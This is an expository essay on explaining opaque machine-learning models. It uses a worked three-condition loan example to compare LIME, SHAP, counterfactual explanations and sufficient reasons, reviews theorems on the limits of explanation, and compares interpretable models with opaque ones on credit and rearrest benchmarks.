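# Opaque models and their explanations: the risks of incomplete, sparse or inaccurate accounts, and how to weigh them

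## What makes a model opaque, and how an explanation of it can fail

A machine-learning model is a program that finds patterns in past cases and uses them to make predictions about new ones, such as whether a borrower will repay, whether a scan shows a tumour, or whether a defendant will be arrested again. Banks, hospitals and courts act on such predictions, often without knowing how the model reached a particular one. A model is *opaque* when the people who rely on it cannot follow how it gets from input to output. An *interpretable model* is one whose builders have restricted its form, for instance to a short list of rules or a small table of points, so that people can follow the calculation. An organisation that uses an opaque model can instead offer a *post-hoc explanation*, a separate account of the model produced after training. Such accounts may be incomplete or partly false. Researchers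 disagree about when they are good enough, and about when an interpretable model should replace the opaque one.

### Complexity and secrecy

A model can be opaque because it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because its owner keeps it proprietary, a distinction Rudin (2018) draws in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. A model can have either property without the other. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam score. Nothing about the network is secret, but they found its internal state hard to convey even though it has only 941 weights. The vendor of COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, does not publish the formula,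 but Rudin takes its documentation to suggest that people could understand the formula if they saw it.

Publishing a complicated model doesn't make it simpler, but it lets outsiders see which variables the model uses and analyse its parts. If the model is secret, they may not even be able to submit test cases. As Rudin notes, an owner who wants to protect a model also has a reason to make it complicated, because a competitor could work out a very simple one from its outputs.

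Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes two kinds of interpretability: transparency, which means some understanding of how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which can tell people something useful without describing the mechanism. Transparency can apply to the whole model, its parts or its training. A model is *simulatable* if a person can take the inputs and step through every calculation in reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation makes intuitive sense on its own. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will converge on a single solution, but they have no such guarantee for deep neural networks.

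On these definitions, a model's type does not by itself determine how opaque it is. A linear model with a great many inputs, or a very deep decision tree, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Parts of a model that look readable can also mislead. Lipton points out that in a linear model of flu risk, the coefficient on vaccination might be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

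### Who needs to understand a model

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, argue that a system can be interpretable only to someone in particular. They distinguish the system's creators, the operators who feed it inputs, the executors who make decisions based on its outputs, the people subject to those decisions, the people whose data trained it, and the examiners who audit it. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, divide people in industry more broadly into those who build models, those who try to break them, and those who use their results. They found that these groups negotiated what counted as interpretable.

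Developers want to find faults, and explanations can reveal some that a model's accuracy does not. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) examines a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The classifier got 94% of unseen posts right, but explanations of single predictions showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

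A professional who acts on a prediction has to decide when to overrule it. A judge who does not know whether a risk score already counts the seriousness of the current charge cannot tell how much to add for it. Rudin raises this objection against opaque models generally. In *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine, is less worried about opacity. Shah describes a hospital model that predicted imminent death partly from visits by a priest. A clinician looking for a medical cause might dismiss the prediction, although it was accurate and the right response was to call the family. Shah thinks a good track record is enough for that purpose, but that the law should require an explanation for automated refusals of loans, jobs or bail.

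A person affected by a decision may want to understand it, contest it, or learn what to change before trying again. Wachter and colleagues treat these as separate aims, and each requires different information. An applicant contesting a refusal needs a fact to dispute, such as a wrong figure for her debts, while one who wants a different answer next time needs to know about something she can change.

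*Managing explanations* (2025), from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, treats explainability as essential for accountability, regulatory compliance and consumer trust. But regulators have to judge a model across many cases, and explanations of single decisions are of limited help with that. Wachter and colleagues expect large-scale statistical analysis to be the better tool for uncovering systematic bias.

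These interests can conflict. A loan applicant wants to know how to lower her risk score, but the lender may fear that she will manipulate it. Rudin argues that a well-designed score should improve only when creditworthiness does. Existing credit scores don't meet that standard. Lipton observes that borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount.

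### Three ways to explain one refusal

Suppose a lender's model approves a loan if the applicant meets at least two of three conditions: a steady income, low debt and a long credit history. One applicant has a steady income, high debt and a short history, so the model rejects her application. The rule is simple enough to check by hand, but it is opaque to her because the lender keeps it secret.

LIME, the method Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, explains a single case by building a *surrogate model*, a simpler model that imitates the opaque one in the neighbourhood of that case. The method generates variants of the case, runs each through the opaque model, and gives more weight to those closer to the original. It then fits a linear model with a limited number of factors to the results, and the factors with large coefficients become the explanation. Three variants of the loan applicant differ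 from her in one condition each. Lowering her debt or lengthening her history turns the refusal into an approval, while taking away her steady income changes nothing. A linear fit therefore gives debt and history a weight of 1 each and income a weight of 0. If the analyst instead counts all eight possible combinations equally, every condition gets a weight of 0.5. So the weight given to income depends on how wide a neighbourhood the analyst chose, and Lipton doubts that anyone can call one setting correct without a stricter definition of the goal. With larger models the method also has to sample its variants, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty in the explanations.

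*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, a *feature attribution* method that gives each input a score for its contribution to the output. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The calculation starts from the average output, then reveals the applicant's inputs one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected output. Since the size of each change depends on which inputs were revealed before it, SHAP averages each input's changes over every possible order. Suppose that half of all applicants meet each condition, independently of the others. The starting chance of approval is then 1/2. Learning that her income is steady raises it to 3/4, learning that her debt is high lowers it to 1/2, and learning that her history is short lowers it to 0. Averaged over all six orders, steady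 income scores +1/6 and the other two inputs score −1/3 each. Adding these scores to the starting chance gives 1/2 + 1/6 − 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, the refusal. Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values meet three requirements together: the scores add up to the output, a missing input scores zero, and an input's score never falls when the model changes to depend on it at least as much as before. SHAP still needs approximations, and a common one assumes that the inputs are independent, though real applicants' income and debt seldom are.

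A *counterfactual explanation* states how the inputs would have had to differ for the output to differ. Wachter and colleagues give the example of an applicant on £30,000 a year who would have got the loan on £45,000. They keep the model fixed and search for the input nearest to the real one that yields the desired output. To measure nearness, they divide the change in each input by how much that input typically varies in the data, then add up the results. This measure favours changing only a few inputs. The refused applicant would have been approved if her debt had been low, and also if her history had been long, and these two counterfactuals are equally close to her. Both are true, and Wachter and colleagues suggest offering people several. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object that distance in the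 data is a poor guide to how much effort a change takes. An extra year in a job might count the same as $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's, so the two lenders could give the same person different advice.

### Two trade-offs under one name

People who speak of a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability may mean either of two kinds of accuracy, which Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) distinguish in *Interpretable machine learning*. *Predictive accuracy* measures how well a model represents the world. *Descriptive accuracy*, more commonly called *faithfulness*, measures how well an explanation represents the model.

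Restricting a model's form leaves fewer candidates, and the best of them may predict less accurately than an unrestricted model would. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy must suffer, particularly for tabular data with meaningful variables. Only measurement can show whether it does for a given task.

Once a model exists, shortening the description of it can make the description less faithful. LIME handles this trade-off by minimising the sum of the surrogate's mismatch with the opaque model and the surrogate's complexity. Wachter and colleagues add a third factor, the size of the region that the explanation covers. A simple surrogate can match the model closely if it applies only to cases very similar to the one being explained.

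Simplifying a model and simplifying its explanation carry different risks. A hospital that replaces a neural network with a rule list risks more wrong predictions. If it keeps the network and cuts the explanation from ten factors to two, the predictions don't change, but the shorter explanation may misinform doctors about them.

Rudin argues that explanations of opaque models must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model, and nobody would need the original. The argument is convincing for a surrogate that gives an output for every input, since one that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases. But a more modest statement can be true of a model without reproducing it. Rudin's discussion of credit models provides an example. These models refuse a loan whenever any one of many listed combinations of facts applies.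 The list may have hundreds of entries, but a single entry that fits the applicant fully explains her refusal.

### What "high debt" leaves out

Two terms from formal logic help distinguish such cases. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues applied them to explanations in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013), a user study of a music recommender. *Soundness* is the extent to which everything in an explanation is true of the model ("nothing but the truth"), and *completeness* is the extent to which the explanation covers everything that drives the model ("the whole truth"). *Sparsity* is how few factors an explanation mentions. A sparse explanation can still be complete if the model is simple enough to describe in one line, and a list of fifty factors can be entirely false. Explanations are usually kept sparse for practical reasons. Barocas and colleagues note that a list of every feature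 in a large model would overwhelm the reader, and that US credit notices in practice give no more than four reasons.

Suppose the lender tells the refused applicant that the reason was "high debt". This is true, since her debt did count against her, but it is incomplete, because the model approves people with high debt if they have a steady income and a long credit history. She might leave her salaried job for better-paid contract work, clear the debt and apply again. She would then meet only the debt condition, and the model would refuse her again. Barocas and colleagues describe how an explanation can lead someone to an unsuccessful attempt in this way if it does not mention what must stay the same. The lender loses a borrower it would have accepted, and may have a complaint to answer. It also gains some power, because it can choose whichever true reason serves its own interests. An auditor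 who reads a thousand notices citing debt could mistake the model for a simple debt limit and never examine credit history, which might be where the model disadvantages young applicants. Wachter and colleagues also warn that a counterfactual explanation that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

"High debt and short history" is also sound, and it is enough to explain the refusal, because with those two conditions unmet, no fact about her income could have led to an approval. It still omits part of the model, which can mislead the applicant. She may read it as instructions for getting approved and think she has to fix both problems, waiting years for a longer credit history, when lower debt alone would be enough as long as her income stays steady. The lender risks revealing its whole rule, because there are only three pairs of conditions an applicant can fail, and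 an outsider who collected a notice for each could reconstruct it. The auditor can test the claim that the model refuses everyone with high debt and a short history, but learns nothing from it about how the model treats other applicants.

The explanation "low income" is false. The model uses only the steadiness of her income, not the amount, and her steady income counted in her favour. If she acts on the explanation, she will try to earn more, which cannot change the result. She will also have no reason to check the lender's figure for her debts, even though an error there could by itself have caused the refusal. The lender's own staff may miss the error for the same reason, and the lender could face a claim that it misstated its grounds. An auditor would examine the wrong variable and might approve or reject the model based on a calculation it never performs.

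Falsehood of this kind can be hard to detect. If everyone the model refused in the lender's records happened to earn less than everyone it approved, a surrogate that used only the size of the income would reproduce every decision. Rudin makes the same point with a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data Rudin has worked with, so a surrogate could imitate the model fairly well and attribute its predictions to race, which the model does not use. A test that compared only the outputs would reveal little wrong with either surrogate.

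## Mathematical results: how short an explanation can be before it must be wrong

Rudin argues that a perfectly faithful explanation would be the model itself. This leaves open how much simpler an explanation can be before it contains errors, and how many it will contain. Several researchers have tried to answer these questions by measuring simplicity and error numerically. They differ mainly in what they count as an explanation. Some require a complete substitute for the model, which gives an output for every possible input, while others require only a few facts that account for one decision. Explanations of the second kind can be both short and exact.

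### Why a shorter program must err somewhere

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function g, written K(g), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes g on every input. The choice of programming language matters little, because a program written in one language can run in another with a translator of fixed length, so switching languages changes K by at most a constant.

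Rao treats an explanation as a second function, g, that imitates the model, f, over all its inputs. The error E(f, g) can be either the average disagreement between the two over the inputs that occur in practice, or their largest disagreement on any input. The explanation error function gives the best result possible at each length:

ε(k) = the smallest error E(f, g) that any g with K(g) ≤ k can achieve.

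Raising k never increases ε(k), because all the shorter explanations remain available. At k = K(f) the error reaches zero, since the model can then serve as its own explanation.

Rao's complexity gap theorem covers everything below that point. If g is simpler than f by more than a constant, the two differ on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f), the length of the shortest program for f, would be at most K(g). That contradicts the assumption that g is simpler. This is Rudin's argument with program length in place of ease of understanding.

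The theorem guarantees only that a simpler explanation will be wrong in at least one case. A model with twenty yes/no inputs has 1,048,576 possible cases, so an explanation that gets one wrong could still be right in more than 99.9999% of them. Rao also gives a minimum size for the largest error, which is the smallest possible difference between two outputs. This minimum amounts to a wrong decision if the model can only approve or refuse, but it is zero if the model produces a risk score that can take any value between 0 and 1, because two such scores can be arbitrarily close.

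Rao states a similar result for average error, but it fails when some inputs never occur. The loan model from the previous section, which approves anyone who meets at least two of three conditions (steady income, low debt, long credit history), shows why. Suppose that everyone in this lender's market with low debt also has a long history, and everyone with high debt has a short one. The rule "approve if debt is low" then matches all the model's decisions and has an average error of zero, although it is shorter than the real rule and leaves out two of the three conditions. An auditor who checked it against the lender's records would find no errors. It would go wrong only if someone who broke the pattern applied, such as a person with high debt, a long history and a steady income, whom the model would approve and the rule would refuse.

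Rao concludes from the complexity gap that regulators cannot have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible explanation error all at once. This follows if "negligible" means no error on any input. But the theorem does not rule out having all three for a regulator who would accept one wrong case in a million, because it sets no minimum on how often a simpler explanation fails.

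Rao estimates how long an explanation of a whole model might have to be if the model is smooth, meaning that its output changes by at most L for each unit of distance between inputs. The method divides the space of inputs into a grid and records one output for each cell. With d inputs, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, keeping every error within δ takes about L√d/(2δ) cells along each side, rounded up, and the total is that number raised to the power d. If L is 1 and δ is 0.1, two inputs require 64 cells and ten require about a trillion. These figures are upper limits that cover even the most irregular smooth model. A particular model may need far less, since eleven numbers exactly describe a linear model with ten inputs. The limit is also lower if the inputs vary together in real cases, so a thousand inputs that vary in only ten independent ways give an exponent of ten.

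### A limit that takes performance into account

Rao's theorem starts with a complicated model and does not address whether a simpler one would have done the job as well. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, start with the task. They consider systems, such as chatbots and image generators, that assign a probability Q(y|x) to each possible output y for a given input x. They measure the task's difficulty by C(y|x), the length of the shortest program that produces the right output y from x.

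They also define complete faithfulness strictly. An explanation qualifies only if a fixed interpreting program can use it to calculate the probability of every output to any desired precision. If e is such an explanation of the system's behaviour on input x, with |e| characters at up to L bits each, then

−log Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c,

where c is a constant that does not depend on the system, the input or the output. The first term is small when the system gives the right output a high probability, so it measures poor performance. The second is the length of the explanation in bits, and the third is a minor correction. In words, poor performance and explanation length together must add up to at least the complexity of the right answer, apart from small terms. The same holds on average over many inputs.

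The proof builds a program that prints the right answer, y. A completely faithful explanation contains enough information to recover the system's probabilities for x. Given these probabilities, a standard coding method that assigns shorter codes to likelier outputs can specify y in about −log Q(y|x) bits. The explanation, this code and a fixed-length decoder together form a program that prints y. Its length must be at least C(y|x), which is defined as the length of the shortest such program.

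Suzuki and Wang conclude that four conditions cannot hold together:

- the task is complex;
- the system performs well;
- people can understand the explanation;
- the explanation is completely faithful.

Since "people can understand it" is hard to define, they replace it with a weaker condition, that the explanation is short. Nobody can understand a text too long to read, so if no short explanation is possible, no intelligible one is either. Their example is a language model with seven billion parameters. The parameters are a completely faithful explanation of the model, but at eight bits each they come to 56 billion bits, and a person reading English prose without a break reads about 4 billion bits a year. In their view, developers will not give up performance and cannot simplify the task, so developers should give up complete faithfulness and explain only the parts of a system's behaviour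 that matter for its use.

The inequality is weaker than this example suggests. A program can always produce an answer by containing a copy of it, so C(y|x) is never much greater than the length of the answer. For a single input, the inequality therefore never requires an explanation much longer than the output. It requires at most about 500 words for a 500-word chatbot reply, and no more than a constant for a yes/no decision. It could require much more for an image of millions of bits, or for the whole system if we apply the same reasoning to a long list of questions and answers taken together. But the 56 billion bits show only that one particular explanation is unreadable, and a much shorter one may exist.

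No one can calculate how short an explanation of a real system can be before it must be wrong, because no general method exists for computing Kolmogorov complexity. Suzuki and Wang accept this. They hypothesize that language is a complex task in the relevant sense because programs wrote text poorly until large language models arrived.

### Short programs that nobody understands

Suzuki and Wang argue that the theorem also applies to long explanations that might be readable because they are regular. Anyone could shorten such an explanation. For example, the digits 01 repeated a million times can be replaced by a one-line loop that prints them. If the task is complex, the system performs well and the explanation is completely faithful, the theorem rules out a short explanation, and therefore a long but regular one too.

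The opposite problem, that a model can have a very short description and still be opaque, is more serious. A few lines of code can generate the digits of pi, but nobody can work out the thousandth digit just by reading the code. Kolmogorov complexity measures a program's length and ignores how many steps it takes to run, a limitation that Suzuki and Wang acknowledge. Their conclusion still holds, because they assume only that an intelligible explanation must be short. Rao goes further and takes Kolmogorov complexity to correspond to the least mental effort needed to understand a function, which implies that the program for pi should be easy to follow. Because it is not, a low value of K would not show that a lender's model is safe to use without further explanation.

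An explanation can also be short and accurate without being informative. Rao points out that describing a model near one case is never harder than describing it everywhere. If the model is smooth and the neighbourhood is small enough, a single number is enough. "Applicants very similar to you have a risk score of about 0.3" is true, but it gives the applicant no reason for the score. Under Suzuki and Wang's definition, "probability of refusal: 100%" counts as a completely faithful explanation of the model's behaviour on the refused loan applicant's application, even though it also gives no reason.

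These results measure how well one function reproduces another. An applicant who asks why the lender refused her usually wants to know which facts about her were responsible, and judging the answer requires a different measure of error.

### The best explanation with a limited number of factors

In computer science, a *sufficient reason* is a set of facts about a case that fixes the model's output whatever the other facts are. On the loan model, high debt and a short history are a sufficient reason for refusal. Sufficient reasons are exact, but for larger models they can contain more facts than a person can take in. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) therefore limit explanations to a fixed number of factors, k, and look for the ones that come closest to being sufficient.

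They measure the shortfall by *relevance error*, the share of cases that fit the stated reasons but get a different decision. In their example, it takes six facts to guarantee a loan approval, including income, debt ratio, citizenship and time in employment. If an explanation can use only two facts, the best one might be an income of at least $65,000 and a debt ratio of at most 30%. If the model refuses 2% of the applicants who meet both conditions, the relevance error is 0.02. If the lender reports this figure, the applicant learns how often the short explanation fails.

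The loan model is small enough to work out by hand. The table assumes that each unmentioned condition is equally likely to be met or unmet, independently of the others.

| Facts stated to the refused applicant | Share of matching applicants the model approves |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| High debt | 25% |
| Short history | 25% |
| Steady income | 75% |
| High debt and steady income | 50% |
| High debt and short history | 0% |

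"High debt" has a relevance error of 25%, because one in four people with high debt has both a steady income and a long history. Adding "short history" reduces the error to zero. Adding "steady income" instead doubles it to 50%. Her income is steady and the model uses that fact, but it counts in her favour, so it makes the refusal harder to explain. A longer explanation can therefore be worse on this measure even if everything in it is true. The percentages also depend on who applies. If almost everyone with high debt had a short history, "high debt" alone would have an error close to zero.

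Finding the best k factors for a large model is hard because there are many possible sets and each is hard to evaluate. With 100 yes/no factors and a limit of five, there are about 75 million sets to choose from. Evaluating one set exactly requires knowing how the model treats every case that matches it, and the other 95 factors can combine in about 4 × 10²⁸ ways. Koriche and colleagues proved that for neural networks the problem is NP^PP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem in which one must guess a solution and then count a vast number of cases to check it. Earlier researchers had proved this for unweighted sets of factors, and Koriche and colleagues extended the result to weighted ones. Because these results describe the worst case, they make it very unlikely that any fast method works for every network, but a particular network may still be easy to explain.

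Weights let an explanation show the direction and size of each factor's effect. In another example, a lender's model sets an interest rate of 8%. A low debt ratio takes 3 percentage points off the rate and a short credit history adds 11, for a total of 8. Koriche and colleagues, who give this example, require the weights to add up to the model's output for the case being explained. LIME fits its linear surrogate without this requirement, and the surrogate's output differed from the model's in all 160 of their test cases.

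### Estimating relevance from fidelity

Since relevance error is so hard to compute, Koriche and colleagues minimise *fidelity error* instead, the average disagreement between the surrogate's outputs and the model's. Anyone who can submit cases to the model can estimate it from a sample. They generate cases near the original by changing each yes/no factor independently with a fixed probability. A parameter σ sets how local the sample is. At σ = 0 each factor changes half the time, at σ = 1 about 27% of the time, and at σ = 3 about 5% of the time. They then proved that

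relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k × fidelity error.

The proof uses the sampled cases for which the surrogate gives the same output as for the original case. Because the surrogate matches the model on the original case, it errs on one of these cases exactly when the stated reasons apply but the model decides differently. These errors are only part of the surrogate's total error, so the fidelity error is at least the relevance error multiplied by the probability of drawing a case with the same surrogate output. That probability is at least the chance that all k factors keep their original values, which is 1/(1 + e^(−σ))^k. Dividing the fidelity error by this chance gives the upper bound on the relevance error.

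With five factors and σ = 1, the multiplier is 1.368 to the fifth power, or about 4.8. A surrogate with a fidelity error of 0.02 could therefore have a relevance error of up to about 0.10, so an explanation that appears wrong in 2% of cases might fail in up to about 10% of the cases to which its reasons apply. The guarantee improves for closer neighbourhoods, with a multiplier of 1.9 at σ = 2 and 1.3 at σ = 3, but it then covers only people nearly identical to the applicant.

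Real fidelity errors are often too large for the bound to be useful. Koriche and colleagues trained neural networks on eight classification datasets, including credit, medical and criminal-justice records, and explained their outputs with five factors at σ = 1. Average fidelity errors for their exact method ranged from about 0.10 to 0.22. The bound multiplies these by 4.8, so it allows relevance errors from about 0.5 to more than 1, and no relevance error can exceed 1 anyway. On eight datasets with numerical outputs, the fidelity errors were at most 0.023, which allows a relevance error of up to about 0.11. The error there is a squared difference, so even 0.11 corresponds to a typical discrepancy of about a third of the model's full output range.

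An explanation can be good even when the bound is weak. Consider a surrogate for the loan model that scores approval as +1 and refusal as −1, and gives debt and history a weight of one half each. If all eight combinations of conditions are equally likely, the surrogate is exact in the half of cases where debt and history are both good or both bad. In the other half, it outputs 0, midway between approval and refusal. By the measure that Koriche and colleagues use, its fidelity error is 0.125, and the bound allows a relevance error of 50%. The true relevance error is zero, because the surrogate's reasons for refusal are high debt and short history, which are sufficient. Koriche and colleagues note that minimising fidelity error can overlook good explanations, because it also counts errors about people to whom the stated reasons do not apply.

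### Counting the factors behind a single decision

An applicant might care less about what guaranteed the refusal than about what would have reversed it. For the refused applicant, the shortest exact answer to "what was enough to get me refused?" has two factors, high debt and a short history. The shortest exact answer to "what change would have got me approved?" has one, because either lower debt or a longer history would have been enough. The minimum length of a faithful explanation is therefore defined only once the question is specified.

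Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, turned this kind of count into a measure called the Sparse Explanation Value (SEV). It compares the person with a reference case, usually a typical member of the population or of the group that gets the opposite prediction. SEV⁻ is the smallest number of the person's features that must switch to the reference values before the prediction changes. SEV⁺ is the smallest number of the reference's features that must switch to the person's values before the reference gets the person's prediction.

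If the reference for the loan model is an approved applicant who meets all three conditions, the refused applicant has an SEV⁻ of 1 and an SEV⁺ of 2. SEV⁻ can also be the larger of the two. Sun and colleagues describe a renter with a high-school education who asks for more than $10,000 and whom a model rates as high risk. Their reference is a low-risk applicant with a mortgage and a bachelor's degree who asks for between $5,000 and $10,000. Raising the loan amount alone makes the reference high risk, so SEV⁺ is 1. Lowering the renter's loan amount doesn't make her low risk unless her housing or education also changes, so SEV⁻ is 2.

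SEV⁺ involves only mixtures of two cases, so it is a much weaker standard than a sufficient reason. Suppose the lender compares the refused applicant with someone who has low debt and a long history but an unsteady income. The model approves this person too, but would refuse them if their debt were high. SEV⁺ is now 1, and "high debt" counts as an exact explanation, even though a quarter of people with high debt get approved. The statement is true only of this comparison, which the lender chooses. Sun and colleagues see the choice of reference as a practical matter that users can adapt to their needs, but it also gives a lender another way to select whichever true reason suits it.

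On real data the counts were usually low. Sun and colleagues trained four kinds of model on the German Credit dataset: two types of logistic regression, a neural network and an ensemble of decision trees. Three of them used up to all 20 features. Average SEV⁺ ranged from 1.00 to 1.10 and average SEV⁻ from 1.29 to 1.74. On adult income data, a logistic regression with almost no zero coefficients had an average SEV⁺ of 2.30. A much sparser one, with 88% of its coefficients at zero, averaged 1.95, so its explanations were only 0.35 factors shorter on average. Home-equity loan data from the credit-scoring company FICO were an exception, with an average SEV⁻ of about 4 for the tree ensemble.

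Sun and colleagues also added a penalty for high SEV during training. On the income data, this reduced the SEV⁺ of every person the model predicted as positive to 1, with a negligible loss of accuracy. None of the logistic regression's coefficients were zero, so a model can be far from sparse and still have a one-factor explanation for each person. These explanations do not together explain the model, however, because different people get different factors. Someone checking the model for bias would have to collect many of them and would still see only how it behaves between each person and the reference.

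Restricting which factors an explanation may mention can make a short answer impossible. Sun and colleagues trained a linear model on the COMPAS criminal-justice records to predict whether defendants would reoffend, and barred explanations from using age or sex, which a defendant cannot change. For 34% of the defendants whom the model predicted would reoffend, no change to the permitted features would reverse the prediction. Retraining the model with the penalty cut this share to about 3% and the average number of factors in the remaining explanations from 3.2 to 1.3, while accuracy fell from 68% to 65%. Sun and colleagues warn that such a restriction can also hide bias, because the excluded features can still influence the model's predictions. An explanation that cites only prior offences would then be true but incomplete, and a defendant could wrongly conclude that age played no part.

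The requirement to move towards a reference can also conceal faults. A tree ensemble predicted that one 23-year-old would reoffend, and a counterfactual search program called DiCE found that the prediction would reverse if his juvenile crimes rose from one to five. Sun and colleagues call this nonsensical and prefer their own counterfactual, in which he has one prior offence instead of two. Theirs is clearly better as advice to the defendant. But if the model does rate a person with more juvenile crimes as less likely to reoffend, its developers need to know, and an explanation limited to sensible changes would not reveal it.

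### Why attribution scores can fail to show a direction

Feature attribution has a separate limit. SHAP's scores add up to the model's output only if all of them are counted, so dropping the smaller ones to shorten the explanation breaks the sum, as Koriche and colleagues point out. If the lender reports only the refused applicant's two largest scores, −1/3 each for high debt and short history, adding them to the baseline of 1/2 gives 1/2 − 1/3 − 1/3 = −1/6, a negative chance of approval.

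Even the full list of scores may not answer a user's question. A user who knows the scores for one case may want to infer how the model behaves for slightly different inputs, for instance whether a little more debt would raise the predicted risk. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that if the attribution method is complete and linear, and the model could be any member of a sufficiently rich class, no way of reading the scores is guaranteed to do better than random guessing at such questions. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, such as the average output. It is *linear* if the scores for the sum of two models equal the sums of the scores for each model. SHAP has both properties.

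A model with one input shows how this can happen. Let debt run from 0 to 1, with all values equally common, and let the applicant's debt be 0.5. One model calculates risk as the square of debt, and another as the square of (1 − debt). Both give her a risk of 0.25, and both average 1/3 across all applicants. Completeness alone then fixes the score for debt at 0.25 − 1/3, or −1/12, in both models. But more debt would raise her risk under the first model and lower it under the second, so no one could tell from the score which model the lender is using.

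The result depends on the range of models that the user has to consider. If the user knew that risk was a straight-line function of debt, a positive score for someone with above-average debt would prove that risk rises with debt. The loan model also belongs to a small class, since there are only 256 yes/no rules on three yes/no conditions. Under any rule where lower debt alone would not have got a refused applicant approved, her debt score could not fall below −5/24, given the same assumptions about the other applicants. A score of −1/3 therefore shows that lower debt alone would have got her approved. Neural networks are a rich enough class for the theorem to apply. It may not apply to an interpretable model, because the model's restricted form lets the user rule out some kinds of behaviour in advance.

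The theorem also concerns the worst case, so it does not show how often attribution scores mislead people about the models in use. Suzuki and Wang observe that it is narrower than the results on program length because it covers only attribution methods. It also does not apply to someone who can query the model directly, who can test whether a little more debt would raise the risk by changing the debt and running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of repeated testing once the user has settled on a specific question. A developer or an auditor with access can do this, but an applicant dealing with a secret model usually has only the scores the lender sends her.

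## Benchmark comparisons: how much accuracy an interpretable model gives up

A lender can avoid the errors of post-hoc explanations by using a model that people can read directly. Many writers on AI assume that such a model would predict less accurately. Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, for example, states that machine learning often involves a trade-off between performance and explainability.

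The best-known picture of this belief is a chart in a 2016 call for proposals on explainable AI from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. It shows accuracy falling smoothly as explainability rises. Rudin points out that the chart isn't based on data and that its axes have no units. A widely read survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), later included its own version, labelled "tentative", with an extra region for the hoped-for improvement from explanation methods.

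Rudin also asks which algorithms such a chart would compare. A decision-tree method from 1984 might well lose to a deep network from 2018, but that could just mean the older method was worse. She claims that simple and complex classifiers often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful features, such as a number of past arrests, once the data is properly prepared, though she does not claim that the trade-off never occurs.

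### Power cables, credit and rearrest

Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data included free-text trouble tickets, results from a new manhole inspection programme, and accounting records for cables going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. The team improved performance more by interpreting its results, correcting problems in the dataset, discarding false assumptions about where the data came from, and retraining. Its most accurate predictors were sparse models built this way.

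Rudin concludes that interpretability can increase accuracy. One project, described by a member of its team, is weak evidence for that, and an opaque model might also have become more accurate with the corrected data. But the case does show that benchmarks, which keep the dataset fixed, don't measure how much an interpretable model helps people find faults in the data.

In a second example, from credit scoring, FICO ran a 2018 competition whose entrants had to build an opaque model of loan default and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models predicted just as well on these data, and an interpretable entry by Rudin and colleagues won one of the prizes.

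The third example is the COMPAS risk score, which draws on more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with a list of three rules, which predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three priors. The list predicts no arrest for everyone else. On records from Broward County, Florida, the list and COMPAS had similar rates of both correct and mistaken predictions.

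An algorithm called CORELS found this list by minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

The constant λ sets how much accuracy the builder will give up for simplicity. At λ = 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if it reduces training error by at least one percentage point.

The comparison is damaging to COMPAS, but it is weaker evidence about opaque models in general. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, without machine learning, and it may be opaque only because it is secret. A rule list that matches its accuracy may therefore not have matched a complex model. Rudin also cites wider comparisons in which interpretable and standard machine-learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well, across many definitions of reoffending and types of crime.

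### Why many models can be about equally accurate

Rudin gives a general reason to expect such results. The *Rashomon set* for a dataset contains every model whose accuracy is within a chosen margen of the best. Several models often fit a finite dataset about equally well, so the set may be large and its members may predict quite differently. A more varied set is more likely to include a model that a simple model can approximate well, in which case the simple model is also in the set.

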